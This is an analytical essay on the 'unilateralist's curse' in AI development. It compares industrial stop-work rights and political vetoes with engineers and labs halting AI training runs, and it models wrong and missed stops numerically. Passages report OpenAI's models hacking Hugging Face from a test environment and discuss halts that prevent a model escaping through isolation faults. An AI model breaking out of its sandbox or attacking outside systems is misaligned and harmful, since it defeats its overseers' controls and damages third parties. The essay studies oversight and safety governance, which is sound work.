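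A fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on 6 August 2012 shows how much harm can follow when no one stops the work. It endangered 19 workers and sent more than 15,000 residents to hospital, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015). The board criticised a culture that encouraged operators to keep units running despite hazardous leaks. East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond* reported that workers had stop-work authority in theory, but surveys found them reluctant to use it. Chevron called the board's description of the refinery inaccurate. In a statement carried by Richmond Standard's *Survey finds Richmond Refinery safety culture strong* (2015), it said its own surveys repeatedly showed that employees and contractors felt supported in stopping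 work. Both sets of surveys could be right, since the people in the 2010 survey also knew they had the authority and often did nothing.

Stops in these industries can last much longer than at Toyota, partly because more people have a say in when they end. Under one agreement at Chevron Phillips Chemical, stopped work resumes only after the affected staff discuss the safety issues and reach a consensus to restart. At Delaware City Refining, a worker's concern goes first to a supervisor and a union steward, then if necessary to the department manager and the local union president. The worker loses no pay even if the hazard turns out not to exist. After the Richmond fire, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that a stop last until the employer resolves the matter or the regulator intervenes.

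If everyone must agree before work can restart, the curse returns after the stop. The five engineers from the earlier example would all agree to resume a sound run at the first review only 42% of the time. With fresh, independent evidence at each review, they would need between two and three reviews on average. If one of them kept making the same mistake, the run would never resume.

Much of this should carry over to AI companies, where staff also face deadlines and depend on the managers whose work they would interrupt. But AI engineers have less personal reason to speak up, which makes silence more likely. Ignoring a warning about a model mostly puts other people at risk, whereas a refinery worker who ignores a leak may die in the fire.

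### Crews that stop jobs every week

Stopping can also be routine. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, studied an organisation that maintains water and sewer pipes. Over three months, the first author went out with six maintenance crews, ten operators in all. On more than half of the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed over almost half their jobs, in whole or in part.

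Crews stopped work easily because nobody treated a stop as an accusation. A crew called the dispatchers, described what the job needed, and moved on without having to persuade anyone. Most reasons for stopping were practical. A bigger crew might do the job more easily, or the repair might cut off customers' water around dinner time. Operators also said that people had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished for it.

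However, crews were less willing to stop when customers had no water or when no replacement crew was available. They also disliked leaving a hole they had already dug, since somebody would have to fill it and dig it again, or a member of the public might fall in. Crews at the most remote depot were the most likely to mention the burden on colleagues, because they often heard what had happened to the jobs they had handed back.

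Havinga and colleagues count as a stop any job that a crew did not finish at the planned time with its usual members, so many of their stops had little to do with danger. Their sample is also small, with ten operators at one organisation. But the study suggests why written rules may not produce stops. All but one of the crews said that some items on their safety checklists were impossible to meet, but they carried on because the next crew would have faced the same problem. The researcher saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once, when a job turned out to lie inside a rail corridor and needed a rail observer, which somebody could arrange.

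AI work sometimes allows a similar solution. An engineer who doubts that a job is safe with internet access could ask for it to run in a closed environment instead, and nobody would have to decide whether the project should exist. Doubts about the model itself are harder to handle this way, because another team that took over the model would face the same danger.

### Hospital teams that any nurse can call

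Many hospitals have a medical emergency team, which any nurse or doctor can call to a deteriorating patient. A call interrupts the work of several specialists and bypasses the patient's own doctors, though it doesn't directly stop anything. The largest randomised test of these teams is the MERIT trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2005. It covered 23 Australian hospitals, of which 12 introduced a team and 11 kept their existing emergency arrangements. Staff could call the team for specified warning signs, such as a very fast pulse or low blood pressure, or because they were seriously worried.

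Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, nearly three times the rate of 3.1 in hospitals without them. The main outcome, which combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care, occurred 5.3 times per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 times without them. Chance could easily explain that difference.

One reason may be that staff often did not call the team. They called it for only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later had an unplanned admission to intensive care, even though staff had written criteria, permission to call because of worry alone, and a team ready to come. Outcomes improved over time in both groups of hospitals, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

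Later reviews found better results. In 2010 Chan and colleagues pooled 18 studies and found that teams were associated with about a third fewer cardiac arrests outside intensive care among adults, but no clear fall in hospital deaths. In 2015 Maharaj and colleagues pooled 29 studies and also found 13% fewer deaths among adults. Most of these studies compared hospitals before and after they introduced a team, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes in care.

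The hospital example applies best to AI work where one person sees the evidence most directly, as a nurse does. A needless call takes a few minutes of a team's time, so one person's worry is enough to justify it. Hospitals also know from decades of experience which pulse and blood pressure readings are dangerous. AI companies have few measurements they understand as well, so their staff would have to rely more on worry, and worry alone may be harder to act on.

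### Vetoes over collective decisions

Parliaments and international bodies have the longest record of one member blocking everyone else. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, any deputy could use the *liberum veto* to end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. A deputy first broke up a session this way in 1652. Roughly a third of the about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Ordinary sessions met only every two years, so one objection could delay all legislation for two years.

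When any one deputy can veto a session, very few objectors can paralyse a large parliament. If each of 170 deputies independently had a 1-in-400 chance of vetoing a given session, about 35% of sessions would fail, even though almost every deputy behaved reasonably at almost every session.

However, Polish deputies often used the veto because magnates and foreign powers, especially Russia and Prussia, had paid or pressured them to break up sessions that threatened those backers' interests, not because they honestly objected. The curse needs only honest errors about the common good, but conflicting interests can produce too many vetoes even when nobody makes such an error. The history therefore shows what a veto held by many people can do, but not how much of the damage came from the curse. Deputies could avoid the veto by forming a confederation, a special session that decided by majority,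 and one such session abolished the veto in 1791.

The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have cast more than 300 vetoes since 1946. Bostrom and colleagues note that the Soviet Union often used its veto in the early years to keep new members out of the UN, and that Russia and China later blocked resolutions on the war in Syria. A vetoed resolution stays blocked until the objecting state changes its mind or the others find another way to act. National interest explains many of the vetoes, and nobody can say how many five disinterested states would have cast.

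AI governance would resemble these cases if companies or governments with competing interests could each halt a shared project. A team of engineers who all want the run to be safe is closer to the original model.

### When the least willing party does not decide

In 1980, the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that the most reluctant state sets the limit on international agreements. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz describe four ways the law can fail.

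Many bodies don't require unanimity. European governments stalled over catalytic converters for small cars in the late 1980s while every state had to agree, then adopted an ambitious rule once a majority could decide. But bodies with a majority rule may still decide by consensus. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce counts from a database of international environmental agreements, in which unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules members followed in practice. Similarly, if a company requires three of five reviewers to agree on a halt, its staff may still give way to a single strong objection, as in the informal vetoes that MacAskill describes.

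Requiring unanimity can also favour the more ambitious side, if an action continues until everyone agrees to stop it. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the Security Council that doubted economic sanctions could in principle have vetoed them. Once the sanctions were in place, lifting them took nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member that still wanted them could keep them in place.

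The same shift happens when an AI project needs everyone's agreement both to halt a run and to restart it, because a veto preserves whatever is already happening unless the rules specify otherwise. The least worried person decides whether a run halts, and the most worried person decides whether it restarts. If any one person could halt a run but restarting it required consensus, the most worried person would make both decisions.

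A third limit is that the status quo may not be the least ambitious option. At a conference in 1996 and 1997, the British government proposed restricting the powers of the European Court of Justice. The proposal needed unanimous support and did not come close, so the unanimity rule, which usually slows European cooperation, protected it here.

Finally, the order of voting can matter. Suppose two reviewers must agree on how to restart a halted run. One prefers a full restart and the other a small trial, but both would accept either over leaving the run stopped. If the full restart comes to a vote first, the cautious reviewer can reject it, knowing that the other will then accept the trial. If the trial comes first, the bolder reviewer can get the full restart in the same way. The person who sets the agenda may therefore have more influence than either reviewer.

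Hovi and Sprinz also describe a state that gave up its veto. In the 1980s, Britain opposed a European directive on pollution from large power plants. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until it was the only one still opposed, and it eventually made concessions. The last engineer objecting to a restart could face similar pressure, even if the objection is right.

### Length, cost to the caller, and who can restart

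| Case | How long a stop lasts | What it costs the person who calls it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's cord | Seconds or minutes | Little, if supervisors respond well | Team leader, on the spot |
| Stop-work authority | Until someone resolves the hazard | Possible retaliation or blame | Managers, sometimes only with the workers' consent |
| Water-utility crews | Until another crew can take the job | Almost nothing | Dispatchers, by reassigning the job |
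| Hospital team | No direct stop, but a team loses some minutes | Possible criticism for a needless call | The team, after seeing the patient |
| Liberum veto | Until the next session, often two years | Often nothing, and sometimes a bribe | Nobody |
| Security Council veto | No limit | Diplomatic criticism | The state that cast it |

Stops did the most damage where they lasted longest and no one could overrule them. Toyota's workers pull the cord far more often than Polish deputies used the veto, but a leader can cancel a pull within seconds. So the number of stops alone is a poor measure of the harm done by letting any one person stop the work.

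How often people use the right to stop work depends partly on the consequences they face for using it. Water crews stop jobs readily when they don't have to justify the stop, while Ford's workers had the same kind of cord as Toyota's and hardly touched it. In most of the industrial cases, though, the conditions that made it easier for people to call a stop also made the stop less harmful. Managers have less reason to punish someone for a stop that is short and easy to lift, so limiting the disruption from halts may lead people to report more dangers.

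### Silence does not cancel the curse

Fear of blame reduces the number of stops, which helps when the any-one rule produces too many, but it also makes people miss necessary stops. Suppose each of the five engineers from the earlier example, who are right 84.1% of the time, acts on only 39% of alarms, the rate at which employees in the 2010 survey intervened. Wrong stops fall from 57.8% to 27%, but missed stops rise from 0.01% to 14%.

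If half of all runs are dangerous and each engineer acts on about 31% of their alarms, the group stops as many runs as it would by pooling the engineers' judgements. If they act on fewer, the any-one rule is biased toward proceeding. But even at 31%, the engineers wrongly stop 22% of sound runs and miss 22% of dangerous ones. They stop the right number of runs but many of the wrong ones, because fear deters them from acting on justified alarms as much as on mistaken ones.

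The imbalance is greater when danger is rare. If one run in 100 is dangerous, the engineers would have to suppress about 97% of their alarms before they stopped fewer runs than they would if they pooled their judgements. They would then miss 89% of the dangerous runs. A company in that position could truthfully complain that most of its halts were needless, even though its staff kept silent about nearly all the real dangers they noticed.

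## How does the bias toward stopping compare with the bias toward proceeding?

If a company's engineers stop a dangerous training run, they prevent their own company's mistake, but a rival may train the same kind of model a month later. When several labs can each build a system, it will exist as soon as one of them judges it safe enough. The most optimistic lab therefore decides for the rest, as the twentieth nation did in the sulphate aerosol example. Inside a lab where any one person can halt work, the most alarmed person decides. An industry can have both biases at once, with each lab stopping too much sound work while some lab still goes ahead with dangerous work.

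### Five labs that can each do the work

Suppose five labs can each do the same piece of work, with the same values and independent errors as in the earlier examples. Sound work is worth +1 and dangerous work is worth −1. The calculations in this section are original to this reference unless the text names a source.

If five labs each have one decision-maker, each decision-maker wrongly goes ahead with dangerous work 15.9% of the time, so at least one lab goes ahead in 57.8% of cases. If five people in one lab can each halt its work, at least one of them wrongly stops sound work just as often.

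Now one lab gives five of its engineers each the right to halt work. That lab will go ahead with dangerous work only if all five misjudge it, which happens once in 10,000 cases. The other four labs work as before, so the chance that at least one lab goes ahead falls only to 49.9%. Closing the cautious lab would give the same figure to one decimal place.

| Labs with a five-holder any-one rule | Some lab does dangerous work | Every lab stops sound work |
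|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 49.9% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 0.49% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 6.5% |

The last lab to adopt the rule makes the most difference. While one lab still relies on a single decision-maker, the risk to everyone is about as high as that person's error rate. Once all five labs have the rule, dangerous work goes ahead in about 0.05% of cases. If a sixth lab with one decision-maker then joined them, the figure would return to 15.9%.

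Wrong stops are much worse for the lab that stops than for the public. When every lab follows the rule, each stops 57.8% of its own sound runs, but all five stop the same sound run only 6.5% of the time. On average, two of the five go ahead, so the public still gets most of the benefit of sound work, but a lab that stopped loses business to one that did not.

A lab acting alone has little reason to let its wrong stops rise from 15.9% to 57.8% of sound runs when this lowers the chance that someone does the dangerous work by eight percentage points. If it required two alarms out of five before stopping, it would wrongly stop only 18.1% of its sound runs, and the chance that some lab does the dangerous work would be 50.0% instead of 49.9%.

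This reasoning applies to dangers that any lab can create, such as a capability that follows from training a larger model. Other dangers exist at only one lab, such as a fault in the software that isolates its models from the internet. If a halt prevents an escape through that fault, rivals that keep working cannot cause the same escape. The any-one rule then cuts the risk from 15.9% to 0.01%, whatever the other labs do.

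In practice the two kinds of danger overlap. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's test environment, so a timely halt at OpenAI would have prevented that attack. But Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Reviewers in series and in parallel

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, final version 1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz apply their models of hierarchy and polyarchy to whole economies. A bureaucracy with a lower and a higher bureau is a hierarchy. A market is a polyarchy because a project that one firm rejects can go to another.

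Suppose two reviewers each independently accept a project with probability p. A hierarchy, which needs both to accept, approves the project with probability p², while a polyarchy, which needs only one, approves it with probability 2p − p². The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless the reviewers are certain to accept or certain to reject. A polyarchy therefore approves more good projects and more bad ones, however one defines good and bad. An AI lab in which any one person can halt a project is a hierarchy, but the labs together are a polyarchy because a project goes ahead if any one lab approves it.

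Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy does better, relative to a hierarchy, when the projects on offer are better. If the reviewers are equally accurate about good and bad projects, the polyarchy is the better system when the chance of a good project times its gain exceeds the chance of a bad project times its loss. An industry can stop meeting this condition even if no one's judgement gets worse. Free competition among labs may have been the better arrangement when a bad model could do little harm, but may stop being so once a bad model can do great harm.

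This comparison leaves out other advantages of competition. Altman and Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But Sah and Stiglitz note that separate decision-makers may fail to coordinate when their choices affect outsiders. This objection is serious for AI, because much of the harm from a lab's mistake may fall on people who had no part in the decision.

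Sah and Stiglitz also compare their systems to electrical circuits, with the reviewers in series in a hierarchy and in parallel in a polyarchy. Edward Moore and Claude Shannon had worked out the mathematics of such circuits in *Reliable Circuits Using Less Reliable Relays* (1956). A relay is a switch operated by an electric current, and it can fail by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open. Two relays in series are less likely than one to let current through by mistake but more likely to block it by mistake, and two in parallel do the reverse. Moore and Shannon proved that a circuit combining both arrangements can make both kinds of failure as rare as the designer wants, provided that it has enough relays, that they fail independently, and that each is more likely to close when it should than when it should not.

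Two labs with two holders each form a circuit of this kind with four switches. Dangerous work goes ahead only if both holders in the same lab misjudge it, and this happens in at least one lab 5.0% of the time. Both labs stop the same sound work 8.5% of the time. A single decision-maker would make each error 15.9% of the time, and four holders in one lab would wrongly stop sound work 49.9% of the time. The bias toward stopping within labs and the bias toward proceeding between labs can partly correct each other if every lab has the rule.

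The correction also depends on how cautious the holders are, because competition among labs can make up for only occasional false alarms. With five labs and five holders in each, sound work is more likely to happen somewhere than it would be with a single holder only if each holder lets it continue more than about 75% of the time. The holders in the example do so 84.1% of the time. If they let only 60% of sound work continue, it would go ahead somewhere in just 33% of cases.

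### When the labs share evidence

The results for five cautious labs look very good because the calculation assumes that all 25 people judge independently. But colleagues share evidence, and labs do too to some extent, because they publish their methods, hire from one another and use many of the same benchmarks. The next table shows the results if errors have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier examples, either only within each lab or among all 25 holders.

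| Errors, with all five labs using the rule | Some lab does dangerous work | Every lab stops sound work |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05% | 6.5% |
| Correlated within each lab only | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Correlated among all 25 holders | 4.5% | 18% |

Correlation makes dangerous work around a hundred times more likely to go ahead. Its effect on sound work depends on who shares the evidence. If only colleagues within a lab share it, each lab stops sound work less often, as in the single-lab example, and the five labs seldom all stop together. If the labs also share evidence with each other, one faulty benchmark can stop all five, leaving no lab to do the sound work.

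In this model, the risk that some lab does dangerous work is 4.5% when all 25 share evidence and 7.2% when only colleagues do. The risk is lower with wider sharing because the labs are more often wrong about the same work, and the harm is the same whether one lab misjudges the danger or all five do.

Cautious labs still do far better than labs with one decision-maker. If errors are correlated across the industry, some lab goes ahead with dangerous work 41% of the time when no lab has the rule, 37% when one has it, and 4.5% when all do. Shared evidence makes the rule less valuable when every lab adopts it, but not much more valuable when only one does.

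### What the labs' own employees claim

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

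The lab employees' claim about acting alone is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the full text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported this as an acknowledgement that no individual lab can risk easing off alone. Despite that pressure, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some work later in the year without waiting for the other to agree, though all of these stops were short.

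The letter is good evidence of what some well-placed insiders believe. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, who know firsthand how rivals affect their companies' decisions. It is weaker evidence of what employees in general believe. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

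Executives also have something to gain from blaming competition, because it makes their own speed look unavoidable. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who says tech companies have a long history of taking one position in public while paying lobbyists to work for the opposite.

The employees describe a different problem from the one in the five-lab calculation. In the calculation, a lab goes ahead with dangerous work because it believes the work is safe. Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but a lab that slows alone risks losing. Labs in that position could all agree that the work is dangerous and still do it. Better evidence would not be enough to stop them, because each would also need some assurance that the others would stop.

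Competition can also make honest errors more harmful. Suppose pressure from rivals leads each of the five decision-makers to proceed whenever their estimate is above −0.5, rather than above zero. Each then does dangerous work 30.9% of the time, and the chance that at least one does it rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. The bias toward proceeding among real labs is therefore probably stronger than the curse alone would produce.

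### A delay of six weeks, or of two or three days

The comparison so far assumes that each lab either does the work or doesn't. In practice, labs mostly delay work, and a delay at one lab may delay the whole field by less. For example, Anthropic decided to put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projects that this will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

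Rivals don't explain all of this difference. As Lifland notes when giving the estimate, Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. A company can keep improving its methods during such a delay and use those improvements once the run starts. The figure is also a projection from a model of AI progress, and the group thinks it is slightly too low.

In the same model, Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones has a larger effect. If developers kept to such a wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group expects it to postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A short wait that applies to every new model can therefore postpone automation more than a longer delay to one run.

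For the legal requirement of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, the corresponding medians are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. These figures have wide ranges around them and are based on the assumption, which Lifland calls generous, that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

Besides postponing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic wanted better security, and it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Storing the weights more safely would be worthwhile even if a rival reached the same capabilities on the original date. But the estimate of two to three days suggests that one lab's pause would not give the rest of the world much time to prepare.

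### Would a cautious lab hand over the lead?

Opponents of stopping alone go further and argue that it can make things worse. If a careful lab stops, they say, its less careful rivals catch up, and one of them builds the next dangerous system with weaker safeguards. The careful lab also loses customers, staff and influence over the rules. Nolan cites experts who say that a company that slows alone could lose ground to less cautious competitors. Curi and colleagues report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries in September, saying "We can't pause" because China would not.

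The longer a stop lasts, the more of its lead a company loses. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company three months ahead would still be in front after a six-week stop. Repeated wrong stops are a bigger threat. Suppose this company reviews sound work every month, its errors in each review are independent of earlier ones, and each wrong stop lasts two weeks. If any one of five holders could stop the work, the company would lose about 14 weeks a year, more than its whole lead. If a stop required alarms from two holders, it would lose about four.

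The argument also depends on rivals being less careful, which is more doubtful for some than for others. The employees' letter has signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so people at all four share the worry. If the lead passes from one of these companies to another, the danger may not change much. It could change more if the lead passed to a lab with weaker security or to a government that would misuse the system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the possibility of such a government taking the lead as a reason for rejecting a general pause.

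Even then, the risk of losing a lead cannot justify a lab doing work it believes is dangerous. In the five-lab example, if one lab stops such work, there is a 49.9% chance that another will do it. If the lab goes ahead because another probably would, the work is certain to be done. To justify going ahead, the lab would have to believe that its own version would be much less harmful than a rival's, and it has little basis for claiming that when its own engineers have just raised the alarm.

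People also disagree about how long a stop needs to be. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause. Lifland expects that getting the risk that low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If a few months are enough, a leading lab or country can stop without falling behind, but nobody in the industry has a large enough lead to do that for years.

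### Would other labs follow?

A lab that stops might lead others to stop too. Amodei has long argued that careful companies can start a "Race to the Top", in which competition spreads good practice. In the second essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. He is judging his own company's strategy, and he doesn't say how many cases there were.

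There was a clearer example in September, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, and Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But letting evaluators in delays a company much less than stopping a training run does. Amodei also thinks one company can let evaluators in alone, whereas he expects limits on the pace of progress to need coordination across the industry, some of which would need government support.

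No stop in 2026 clearly prompted another. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed incidents with its own models. Amodei did cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the whole industry to slow down, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. Anthropic later delayed its pretraining run, but Amodei said this was not because of any incident. OpenAI's accident may have influenced Anthropic's caution, but that would be a reaction to the accident rather than to OpenAI's pauses.

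Altman seems to have wanted agreement first. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September, and adds that agreement might be hard to reach. Days later he said that shifting the focus to safety would have a downside but be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). Both companies have since acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A company's stop is more convincing to others if it accepts that disadvantage, but the disadvantage also gives them a reason not to join in.

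Labs may copy a leader's speed as well as its caution. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more power to raise others' standards but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself to set an example. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, so that a rival that matched them would still not be safe. By this reasoning, a lab that wants others to slow down sets a better example by stopping than by staying ahead.

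If other labs do follow the leader, they will also copy its mistakes. In the earlier example, any one of five holders can halt work at one of the five labs. When that lab stops, each other lab that was going to proceed might stop too.

| Chance that a willing lab copies the stop | Some lab does dangerous work | Every lab stops sound work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.9% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 28% | 6.5% |
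| 90% | 6.2% | 41% |

When other labs copy one lab's stops, that lab's right to halt becomes far more useful against dangerous work, but its bias toward stopping also spreads to the whole industry. If nine in ten willing labs copy a stop, a single nervous engineer at the leading lab can often end sound work everywhere. If the leader required two alarms instead of one, sound work would stop at every lab only 13% of the time, and dangerous work would go ahead somewhere in 6.5% of cases, hardly more than before. The more a lab expects others to follow it, the more reason it has to check an alarm before a long stop.

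Labs would make fewer mistakes by sharing the evidence behind a stop than by copying the stop. Five decision-makers who acted on their average estimate would make each kind of mistake 1.3% of the time, or about 10% if the errors in their estimates were correlated. The rates would be the same for five people who shared the right to halt work in one lab. Armstrong thinks international negotiations already work somewhat like this. He doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because countries have learned to negotiate until all the powerful ones at least grudgingly accept the result. They also share information and estimates as they negotiate.

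Competition law makes this harder for AI companies because regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as collusion. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. According to Constantin, European companies cannot request a similar waiver because the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and the only informal protection it has since created for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability.

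## Is a wrong stop cheap enough to accept the bias?

Someone can accept that the any-one rule stops too much sound work and still defend it, on the grounds that a needless pause does little harm and a missed danger may do a great deal. The argument has four premises:

1. A wrong stop is reversible, because the work can resume.
2. A wrong stop costs little.
3. A missed stop may be neither reversible nor small.
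4. A stop gives people time to learn whether the alarm was justified.

If all four are true, the loss ratio is high, and a high enough ratio makes one alarm sufficient even when several competent colleagues are calm. But the premises are true of some stops and false of others. An hour's halt of one job costs little and is easy to reverse, while a halt of half a year may be neither cheap nor reversible. (The calculations in this section are this reference's own unless the text names a source.)

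### The value of keeping a choice open

The fourth premise has the best-developed theory behind it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that postponing an irreversible decision can be worthwhile in itself, a benefit now often called *option value*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. Someone must decide whether to develop a tract of land now or preserve it for the time being. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows whether it will turn out better than preservation, but everyone will know by the next period. Option value is the gain from choosing after learning rather than before:

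option value = E[max(go, stop)] − max(E[go], E[stop])

E is the expected value, the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Option value is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it.

Suppose a lab sees an odd test result and thinks a training run has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A sound run would gain 100 units, a dangerous one would lose 1,000, and a cancelled run is worth zero. Continuing has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. If the lab could first learn which kind of run it had, it would continue only a sound one, and the expected value would be 0.95 × 100 = 95. The option value of waiting to find out is therefore 95 − 45 = 50. A two-week pause that loses 5 units but shows whether the run is dangerous is well worth it, even though the run is probably sound.

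If the pause reveals nothing, the lab loses 5 and faces the same decision as before. An investigation that gives the right answer 80% of the time has an option value of 21. One that is right only 60% of the time has none, because the lab should continue whatever the investigation finds. The OECD likewise lists an opportunity to gather new information as a necessary condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

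In Arrow and Fisher's model, developed land stays developed, but a lab that doesn't stop a training run today can usually stop it next week. Continuing is irreversible only if the harm happens before the next chance to stop. The lab should therefore also consider investigating while the run continues. In the example, that is better than pausing unless a dangerous run has more than a 10% chance of causing harm within the two weeks. Option value is a good reason to halt a model that may have reached the internet, but a much weaker reason to halt a run over a fault that would matter only after release.

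### Using the time

How much people learn during a pause also matters on a larger scale. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom, who is also the first author of the 2016 paper on the unilateralist's curse, asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the simplest version of his model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, or 1,400 if superintelligence arrives safely and cures ageing. While they wait, some die of ordinary causes, but safety research lowers the risk that superintelligence kills everyone.

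The best waiting time depends on how fast research reduces the risk. For a risk of 20% today, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 2.6 years if research halves the risk every year, and about eight months if it cuts the risk by 10% a year. If research does not reduce the risk, people should wait only if the risk is above 97%.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the weeks and months after a system is ready but before its full deployment, because researchers can then study the actual system. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, researchers learn less from a stop early in development than from an equally long one near the end, so a project has more reason to accept false alarms near the end.

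Another of Bostrom's models adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best policy is to launch soon after repeated passes and wait after failures, which a fixed delay does not allow. Such tests separate terrible systems from passable ones but rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. Likewise, a halt has no option value if managers will restart the run whatever the review finds.

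Amodei made a similar point in September, writing that the industry "must make wise use of the time we gain" by slowing down. The time gained when an engineer halts work can be easier to use well than the time gained from an industry-wide slowdown, because the engineer's halt starts from a specific worry that somebody can check.

### Can a lab undo a stop?

A lab that halts a run loses time, but it need not lose the computing it has already done, because it can restart from a saved copy of the model. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time is linear. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and notes that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes means missing the chance to act.

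For an AI company, that chance may be its lead over rivals. In the earlier example, the run is worth 100 units and an investigation is right 80% of the time. If the probability that a rival makes the run worthless during the pause is above about 24%, the lab does better to continue without investigating. The public loses less because it may get the same benefit from the rival, as in the five-lab example.

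Repeated false alarms can also make later warnings less effective. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which pausing AI might backfire. In one, a pause comes too early, people conclude that it was pointless, and they are less willing to pause when it would help. In another, everyone ignores the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave the warnings lose credibility. Bostrom offers these as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are. A lab whose engineers had called ten needless halts might likewise take the next one less seriously.

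A temporary stop may also become permanent. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, they may think "not today". The restart of a halted training run could be put off in the same way if someone has to approve it and would take the blame for an accident. Bostrom thinks that competition among several developers would probably prevent endless delay. A developer with close rivals therefore loses more by stopping but is also less likely to stay stopped for too long.

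### What stops cost when they add up

Wrong stops can add up to a large loss of time even when each one does little harm. Suppose 1,000 employees can each halt a company's frontier work, and each does so wrongly only once in every 20 years that the work is running. Even with such reliable employees, there would be a wrong stop after every week or so of work. If each stop lasts an hour, the company loses about two days a year. If each lasts a day, it loses about 44 days, and if each lasts two weeks, the work is idle for two-thirds of the time.

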